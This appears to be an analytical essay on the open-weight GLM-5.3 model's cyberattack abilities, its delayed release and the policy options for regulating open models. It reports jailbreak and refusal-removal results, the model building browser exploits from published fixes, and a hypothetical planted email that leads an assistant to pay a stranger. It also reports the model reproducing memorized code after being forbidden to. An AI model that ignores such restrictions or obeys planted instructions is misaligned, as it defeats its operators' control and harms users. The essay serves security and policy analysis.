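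Simply loosening the safeguards would again let attackers get help by lying about their purpose. AsiaOne reports that attackers in recent breaches persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defence work. Hosts that trust the stated purpose of a request will help such people, but judging requests by their technical content will block investigators. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted in the same report, recommends deciding who may use which abilities instead of refusing the same requests from everyone. Hosts could do this with identity checks, but they would have to approve many more defenders in advance, or very quickly in an emergency.

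It is unclear how much attackers have gained from the model. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that the model could help attackers who had broken into a system find inventive ways to move further through it. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get around the model's refusals. But Baker said many of the AI-written attack programs in circulation were not very good, and most criminals still lacked the skill to use these models on a large scale. Both men spoke shortly after the release, and criminals may have become more skilled since.

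## GLM-5.3: a delayed release, and the dispute over what followed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after publishing GLM-5.2, but this time it held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai wanted two more weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

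Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April for a similar reason, giving it only to selected defenders. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only until a set date, after which anyone could download it. By the end of October, outside researchers had good evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do, but there was much less evidence of what criminals were doing with it. People who accepted the same test results disagreed about how much to worry.

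### Two weeks with selected partners

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to later training. In the card, Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. This seems slightly inconsistent with Axios' report that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Perhaps Z.ai was surprised by how far the skill spread, since its own figures show a modest gain in finding flaws and much larger gains in turning them into attacks.

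| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws), % | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's script engine), % | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

A lead of less than one point on CyberGym means little, and GLM-5.3 was well behind both closed models on the other two tests. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that the six hours on ExploitGym are adjusted for the speed at which each model produces text, so they are not clock time. Z.ai's adjustment stops a slow server from lowering a model's score, but the result therefore does not show how long an attack would take.

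During the delay, only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive functions. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls this a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai had tested the model with two Chinese universities and several security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the tests found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of these flaws as medium to high risk, while Axios describes them as high or critical.

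Z.ai presented all this as help for defenders. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

The weights were on Hugging Face by 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Noze dates their release to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline. Anyone could download them without approval. Hugging Face's record of the repository, *GLM-5.3*, has shown 442,064 downloads, though such counts include repeated and automated downloads. Other people have published at least 37 compressed versions of the model and three fine-tuned ones.

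The licence is the same as the permissive MIT licence except for one clause, which applies above 10 billion dollars and so presumably affects only very large companies. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters and a plain MIT licence. Neither licence would stop criminals, who have no reason to comply.

Hardware is more of an obstacle, as it was with GLM-5.2. The full model has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes. That is little more than two bits per parameter, and compressing a model that much usually makes it less capable.

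### What a delay can achieve

A staged release gives a model to a few trusted users first and to more people later. A company that hosts its model can stop between stages or withdraw access if something goes wrong. Neither is possible once the weights are published, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release. Any benefit from the delay therefore had to come before the weights were published.

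A developer can use a release delay to improve the model's refusals, which may deter casual users even though determined ones can remove them. Z.ai's two-week delay seems to have done little to improve them, since outside testers either got past the refusals easily or encountered none.

The other use is to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Two weeks is short for this, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and get it onto users' machines. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos gave defenders far longer. Its partners had had that model, which is comparable to GLM-5.3, for more than four months when Z.ai published its weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Most of defenders' head start over users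 of GLM-5.3 therefore came from a decision by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and went to the organisations Anthropic had chosen.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's developers, like those of many open-source programs, publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update, leaving a period called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model produced attacks that compromised six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read any file on the victim's computer and steal passwords saved in the browser.

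Users could not have protected themselves by updating promptly, because no update was available yet. A delay in releasing the model therefore has to last until users have the new versions. If it ends when the fixes are written, it may end at the worst moment, with thousands of them public but not yet installed. Software makers can shorten that gap by shipping fixes as soon as they publish them, which would help no matter which model an attacker used.

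Even a much longer delay would have had a limited effect. All of GLM-5.3's gains came from further training of a base model that it shared with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another company with enough money and skill could have tried similar training without waiting for Z.ai.

### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI found it to be "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model.

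Anthropic followed on 29 September with a study by Fasano and colleagues, which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from a finding that a free rival is dangerous. The finding also supports its decision to restrict Mythos. These are reasons to check the results against independent tests.

The main result comes from ExploitBench. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. GLM-5.3's 12% success rate can't be compared directly with the 54% on Z.ai's model card, because Anthropic counted only complete attacks, while Z.ai's score gives partial credit for each capability the model gains on the way to one. CAISI had earlier scored Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, close to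 Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. If the two organisations scored the test in similar ways, this also suggests that the models are nearly level.

In a second test, models had to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Anthropic interprets this as GLM-5.3 crossing a threshold that GLM-5.2 had not. So few successes are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the ExploitBench results.

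An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI, which does not sell a rival model, got much the same result with Firefox, though its attacks started from published fixes.

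Attacks of this kind may be cheap. According to the French site Le Fil IA's machine-written summary of a news report (2026), a reliable attack on Chrome that Anthropic built with the smaller Flash model cost $20.40. The summary also describes CAISI's own tests as confirming Anthropic's findings, although CAISI in fact published first.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found on 30 October that it was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at building attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The claim that GLM-5.3 is a large step up therefore does not depend on either Z.ai or Anthropic.

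Anthropic's figures on safeguards have less support from other sources. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $1,200. That is far less than the several million dollars OpenAI imagined an attacker spending on malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, but removing refusals is only the first part of such fine-tuning.

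The comparison with Claude is fair from an attacker's point of view, because it compares what an attacker can download with what they can rent. But the closed models had their hosts' safeguards switched on, as in CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2, so the result does not establish that Z.ai's refusal training was worse than Anthropic's.

### Longer attacks, and answers from memory

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once each, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none of the multi-stage attacks Irregular set it. The scenarios were based on real incidents. In the three it completed, GLM-5.3 started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own tools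 when they failed. It did not refuse any of the 13 tasks.

The model had thus partly overcome its predecessor's main weakness, which was difficulty sustaining a long attack. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Completing a scenario "at least once" is also a lenient standard, more relevant to attackers who can fail unnoticed than to those who get a single try.

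Irregular also studied how the model reached its answers in tests of finding flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what changed without working out why the change is dangerous.

This was within the rules of the test, and closed models do it too. But it makes scores for finding flaws in well-known software hard to interpret, probably including CyberGym scores. Z.ai blocked most websites during its CyberGym runs to prevent cheating, but that doesn't stop a model from using what it already remembers. This objection applies less to the browser experiments, because they involved unknown flaws or very recent fixes.

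In a separate test, Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory. The model still repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably the model follows such restrictions before they give it more access. A defender who runs GLM-5.3 as an agent should therefore use the harness or the network to keep it away from certain machines, rather than rely on a written instruction.

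### The case for alarm, and Lambert's reply

Warnings about models of this kind began with Mythos. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities could be severe, and Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

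joshuasaxe181906 made a more detailed argument for concern in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written before GLM-5.3. Cybercrime is an economy, with brokers who sell access to hacked networks, services that move money and markets for hacking tools. No single task holds this economy back, so an agent that is fairly good at all of them could change far more than a model that is excellent at one. One criminal could supervise a team of agents at different stages of several break-ins, and if the agents ran on private hardware, no company would see the requests. This argument does not depend on a model being as good as Mythos, and it fits Irregular's results better than the idea that one model would be a devastating weapon by itself.

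Lambert, who writes about open models, took the other side in early October. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month and had, in Lambert's view, crossed the Mythos threshold, yet Lambert saw "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert also argued that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with security incidents becoming more common as an existing trend accelerated. People who expected unprecedented harm had made a testable prediction, and Lambert thought events would soon prove it wrong.

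Events in late October tested this view. Researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and one in the code-hosting software GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". News of a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed. On 30 October Lambert returned to the argument and largely stood by it, but admitted that he was "nervous about it" and was not a security expert.

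Lambert conceded that "fine" had been too vague a word. Lambert now thinks the industry will be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and that some people in AI safety had described this reasonably. But most of the trouble so far had fallen on companies that run large digital services, and public infrastructure was still working. The Wall Street Journal had reported that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

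Lambert's best point is that an exploit doesn't cause harm by itself. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox works only if the attacker sets up a website and gets people to visit it. The attacker then has to do something profitable with the stolen files and avoid getting caught. If a model makes one of these steps almost effortless, the attacker still has to do the others. joshuasaxe181906 would presumably reply that agents can help with several of them, and Irregular's three completed scenarios are some evidence for that.

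The claim about April is weaker. GLM-5.3 reached the public after Anthropic's partners had spent months using Mythos to fix flaws, whereas a leak in April would have come before that work. A quiet September, if it was quiet, shows only what happens when such a model appears after the fixes. The same evidence could even support Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, if the fixes are part of the reason little happened.

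A Lawfare commentary, also published before GLM-5.3, accepts much of the alarm but reaches a practical conclusion closer to Lambert's. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing their own and private systems. Epoch AI's patch-gap result gives that work a specific target.

### Why attacks are hard to trace to a model

Lambert's remark in early October was one observer's impression after one month, and a public link between an attack and GLM-5.3 would be slow to appear for several reasons.

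Investigators find the commands an attacker ran and the programs left behind, but these don't normally identify the model that wrote them. The host of a closed model can also search its own records, and Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies who used Claude in this way. Nobody has such records for a private copy of GLM-5.3. Public reports will therefore tend to feature closed models even if criminals prefer open ones. Hugging Face could not name the model behind its own breach in July, and the public learned which model it was only because OpenAI came forward.

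The description of an attack on Taiwan's government could easily mislead readers about which model was involved. Axios reports that, in the week of Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents. The attackers could not have downloaded GLM-5.3, because its weights were not yet public. "Open-source agent" may also refer only to the harness, and a harness like OpenClaw can run on a closed model.

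The Binance theft is also weak evidence about open weights. Lambert already cautioned that cryptocurrency firms have a long history of such losses. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026), and Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, some of which may have come before GLM-5.3's release. The attackers did hijack an AI tool, but it belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in November that the hijacking was the only new step and that the others needed no AI.

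An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 in late August also needed time to find machines to run it on, build or adapt a harness, choose victims and get into their systems. Skilled groups often stay hidden for as long as they can, and someone who finds an unknown flaw may save it for later. One quiet month is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening, but it does count against the most dramatic predictions, under which the damage would have been obvious.

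The disclosures of Black October are even harder to interpret, because the person reporting a flaw is often a defender. Anthropic's partners had found over 10,000 flaws and Z.ai had listed 2,436, and many of these would eventually become public whether or not anyone attacked. One would expect a steep rise in disclosures if defenders were using AI well, but also if they were rushing to fix flaws that attackers had found first. The number of disclosures is not enough to tell which of these happened, or which model, if any, found the flaws.

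Many disclosures do lead to a fix, though, and a fix published before users receive it opens a patch gap of the kind Epoch AI exploited. Defenders who use GLM-5.3 to find more flaws could therefore temporarily give attackers more flaws to exploit. Security companies could watch for this by measuring the time between a fix's publication and the first attacks on that flaw, without identifying which model anyone used. If open-weight models are making criminals faster, that interval should shrink, especially for flaws that used to take an expert weeks to exploit.

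## The EU AI Act and other controls on open models with tools

Developers usually decide alone whether and when to publish a model's weights. Z.ai, for example, chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and then publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

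The European Union's AI Act has been described as one of the most comprehensive laws covering open models. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, with lighter ones for open models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But the Act deals mainly with developers, and much of the risk from open models with tools depends on what other people later do with the weights.

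### Duties that open models escape

The Act treats a model separately from a system built on it. For example, GLM-5.3 is a model, and an assistant that uses it to answer email is a system. A company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market is the model's "provider". The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

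The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, gives these providers four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The first two do not apply to open-source models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Article 54, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, normally requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but it exempts developers of open-source models.

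Some models described as open fail the licence test. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a further licence. Meta's original LLaMA, which was for research only, would have failed. The Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss should pass. GLM-5.3 is harder to judge because its licence has a clause that applies above 10 billion dollars. If the Commission treats this like a limit on users, Z.ai must provide full documentation for GLM-5.3 but not for the smaller Flash version, which has a standard MIT licence. The developer also must not make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

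A model with "systemic risk" loses these exemptions whatever its licence. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below that line if it is as capable. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the threshold:

`training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens`

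GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, so by this rule it would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens of training. The larger gpt-oss model uses about 5 billion and would need more than 300 trillion tokens. The rule leaves out much of the computing used in reinforcement learning, but it shows how a model that uses few of its parameters at a time can become quite capable without reaching the threshold.

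Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists testing the model (including by attacking it), reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from cyberattacks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions hacking and loss of human control among the risks these developers must address.

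Some of these duties fit open-weight models poorly, because a developer can hardly protect weights that anyone may download or notice incidents on computers it cannot monitor. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges that monitoring is difficult. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open models to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and warnings to those who will build on the model.

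Open-source systems have their own exemption under Article 2(12). According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act applies to them only if they are high-risk or come under its bans or transparency rules. The exemption probably covers an open harness such as OpenClaw.

### What the Commission can enforce, and what the EU has changed

The duties for model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

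Taking a hosted model off the market cuts off its users in the EU, but doesn't stop people from using open weights they have already downloaded. The office's power to evaluate open models is therefore most useful before release. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

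The EU amended the Act a few days before enforcement began. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, lists 11 changes in force since 27 July 2026, and none of them affects the exemption in Article 53. The largest change delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final text moves these deadlines.

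The amendments also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover open-source systems too.

### A foreign model, a European firm and a user at home

Suppose a developer outside the EU publishes a capable model's weights under an open licence. A European firm uses the model to build an assistant with tools for sending email and making payments. A user then downloads the same weights, modifies the model so that it no longer refuses requests, and connects it to similar tools at home. The table shows what the Act requires of the developer, the firm and the user.

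| Who | Main duties | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, if the model has no systemic risk | Copyright policy, training-data summary, cooperation with the authorities | AI Office |
| Developer, if the model has systemic risk | All four duties in Article 53, an EU representative, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | AI Office |
| European firm | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; more if the assistant has a high-risk use | National authorities |
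| User at home | None for purely personal use | Nobody under the Act |

The AI Office may struggle to reach the developer. A company with no staff, sales or representative in the EU has little reason to pay a fine, and the exemption means most open models don't need a representative. The developer can also avoid being the provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, a foreign developer generally remains responsible when another company builds its model into a product for the EU market, even if that company received the model outside the EU. But if the developer has clearly ruled out such use, the other company becomes the model's provider. A firm that ignores such an exclusion could have to document a model it did not train.

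The firm's assistant is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Ordinary email and payments are not among them. If the firm let the assistant sort emailed job applications, stricter rules would apply, but only from December 2027.

For now, the firm mainly has to build in a notice telling people they are dealing with AI. The notice would not stop an email with planted instructions from making the assistant pay a stranger. If the assistant is not high-risk, the Act does not require the firm to test for such attacks or to have a person approve each payment. Liability may give the firm a better reason to do both. Gomes notes that companies using modified models can be liable for defective products under a separate EU directive.

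The firm also gets less help from an open model's developer than from a closed model's, because the exemption means the open model's developer need not provide the information that Article 53 would otherwise guarantee the firm. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets firms report a model provider that breaks the rules, but an open model's developer that supplies no documentation may not be breaking any. However, the firm can test and alter an open model's weights.

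Supervision is also split between the AI Office and national authorities. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office has sole responsibility for a system only if the same company or group developed both the system and its model. National authorities would therefore supervise the firm in the example. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight EU member states had told the Commission whom to contact about such supervision, although the deadline was August 2025.

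The user's change is too small to give them a provider's duties under the Act. The European Commission says that only people who make significant modifications take on these duties, and its guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Vonk estimated the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at $1,200. At $2 an hour, that would rent a fast GPU for 600 hours, enough for at most about 2 × 10^21 calculations, or less than a thousandth of the threshold.

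Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot", because the most dangerous modifications are among those that need the least compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the Commission could revise them without changing the Act. But a threshold low enough to cover this user would also cover thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study, also warns that the rules leave loopholes for open-source models and for fine-tuning by downstream developers.

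Criminal law still applies if the user commits fraud. Someone planning fraud also might not count as a purely personal user, but they are unlikely to complete the required paperwork. In practice, the police would have to find them after the harm was done.

### Hugging Face and uncensored models

The user may not have to remove the refusals, because other people publish altered copies. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified models on requests such as those for election disinformation and help with crime. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19% of unsafe requests, and modified ones complied much more often.

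A hosting platform is easier to reach than its anonymous users. Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage systems, break into them or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' record of the policy, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, and the company can suspend the accounts responsible. It can also respond more mildly to a model that users flag as high-risk, by making the model less visible, asking the owner to make it private, or restricting who may download it.

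However, not every uncensored model is designed for hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the company seems to apply the rule unevenly. In early October, it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models also stayed up, including one whose makers say it produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one of these models.

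A rule about what a model is designed for is easiest to enforce by checking the model's label, but an uploader can get around that check by deleting two words from the name and publishing the same weights again. Hugging Face could test how models behave instead, but a ban on models that help with hacking would cover some original models as well as altered copies. For example, the original GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks that CAISI gave it as an agent.

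Specialists are divided. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering models without safeguards to everyone is different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, said that doing so merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, felt "a bit torn".

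GitHub's policy explicitly allows code that can be used for both attack and defence, because security researchers learn from it. GitHub restricts access only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. The policy is at least easier to apply consistently than one that requires guessing each author's purpose.

Strict rules on one site can also lead users to move models to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people after payment companies pressed it to change its rules, and that its users organised to copy the models to Hugging Face. A ban by Hugging Face would probably have a similar result, although models on obscure sites are harder to find. In the worked example, a ban would hinder someone looking for a ready-made uncensored model, but not a user who alters a private copy.

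### Proposals in the United States

The US government has been reluctant to restrict open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a 2024 federal report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor open-weight models and act if they became more capable. The government's current voluntary framework for frontier models reportedly leaves open models out. A voluntary scheme could not have forced the developer in the example to delay release, but one that included open models could at least have offered it testing beforehand.

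Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate frontier models in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
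- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Requiring approval before release would suit open weights best, because a regulator could still stop the release at that point. If the developer in the example were American, a regulator could test the model with its refusals removed and tools attached, much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and then refuse permission. But if the developer were in China, an American refusal would not remove the weights from Chinese sites. China's 2023 rules cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they mainly address content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

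The liability rule might help if a planted email made the firm's assistant pay a stranger, because the payment could count as an unintended action by the model. A fraud that the user at home deliberately arranged probably would not. Courts would also have to decide how much to blame the model's developer when another company supplied the payment tool and chose not to ask for approval.

### Limits set by banks and other services

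Both the firm's assistant and the user's altered model need someone else's service to move money. Whichever model sends the request, a bank can limit the size of payments, delay the first payment to a new recipient or ask the customer to confirm on a phone. EU payment rules already generally require a second proof of identity for online payments, with some exceptions. In the example, these older rules may do more to stop an unwanted payment than the AI Act.

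A confirmation request lets the assistant's owner refuse a payment set up by planted instructions, but someone running a model at home to commit fraud can approve the payment themselves or trick someone else into approving it. The bank must then look for suspicious patterns, as it does with fraud by people. An email provider can stop a model from sending a million messages but may not notice ten carefully written ones.

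Services can set such limits in biology too. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recommends stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order. A company can refuse to make a dangerous sequence, whichever model helped design it. But these controls cannot prevent work that needs no outside service, such as writing a malicious program on a private computer.

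### The case for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want the conditions for releasing weights to become stricter as models become more dangerous. A developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks before publishing a capable model. For some future models, access to the weights might be limited to verified users with an approved purpose, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases. They argue that because release is permanent, a government that waits for clear evidence of harm may act too late.

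They also think developers should not set the standard themselves. They give OpenAI some credit for testing gpt-oss, but note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. A shared standard would at least remove the advantage of skipping such tests.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers. The first, for learning, would consist of openly downloadable models with limited abilities. The second, for research and business, would add registration and monitoring as models become more capable. The third would cover the most capable models. Their weights would not be public, and only vetted organisations could use them. An independent body would assess each model's abilities, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record. The strictest result would decide the model's tier.

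Their autonomy scale takes tool use into account. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools with a person's confirmation, and at level 2 it carries out longer plans with human checks. At level 3, it works for long periods with authority to act on its own, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs. A system at level 3 or 4 is more likely to fall into the strictest tier.

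In the worked example, though, the same weights can be at any of these levels, such as level 0 in a plain chat window or level 3 in an assistant that pays bills without asking. If the assessors judge the model as the developer publishes it, they may put it in too low a tier, and by the time the firm adds payment tools it is too late to withdraw the weights. If they assume the most autonomous harness anyone could build, nearly every model that calls tools well belongs in the strictest tier.

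The safety test has a similar problem. Toh and Jain would give a model with removable safeguards the narrowest access in its tier, or move it up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. No developer of a capable open-weight model can currently supply that evidence, because attackers can remove every known safeguard. Applied strictly, the rule would leave few open-weight models in the middle tier, where Toh and Jain want to preserve many of the benefits of openness.

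Unlike the AI Act, a tiered scheme that worked would stop the user in the example at the first step, because there would be no weights to download. Nobody would need to detect the small change that removes the refusals. But the scheme would work only if the countries that produce capable models, especially China, agreed to take part.

### The case against restricting weights

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restrictions would mostly move the risk elsewhere. People who cannot get a model legally may turn to unofficial copies or foreign services that nobody supervises. Gomes points to computer chips as a precedent. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips past American export controls. Model weights are far easier to smuggle, because one downloaded copy can supply everyone else.

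Restrictions would also seriously harm countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which only 30 had data centres with GPUs. Open models let other countries run AI on their own machines and adapt it to their languages and laws. Rules made by a few rich countries could leave these countries dependent on foreign companies.

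Open-weight models are not the only ones that can lose their safeguards. Gomes notes that researchers removed them from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But this argument is less convincing because, as Toh and Jain point out, the host of a closed model can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, while nobody can do this to the user in the example.

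Gomes would move controls from the weights to the hardware. Chips would prove what they were running and keep records of training, and anyone who withheld this proof would have limited access to computing. An international body, loosely modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system. This might reveal a large secret training project, but it does not fit the worked example well. As Gomes stresses, removing refusals takes very little computing, so a limit low enough to prevent it would also affect ordinary work. The user could also keep using an older chip. Gomes acknowledges the problems of old hardware and civil liberties, and argues for combining several kinds of control.

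Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to restrictions on principle. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), he compares a model to a hammer, which helps or harms depending mostly on how responsibly someone uses it. He cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July breach as evidence that open models strengthen defence, and accuses closed-model companies of using safety fears to hold back competitors.

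The law already treats the user in the example roughly this way, holding them responsible for any crime committed with the altered model. The comparison fits the firm's assistant less well because, unlike a hammer, the assistant can read a stranger's email and then pay the stranger, even when its owner has been careful.

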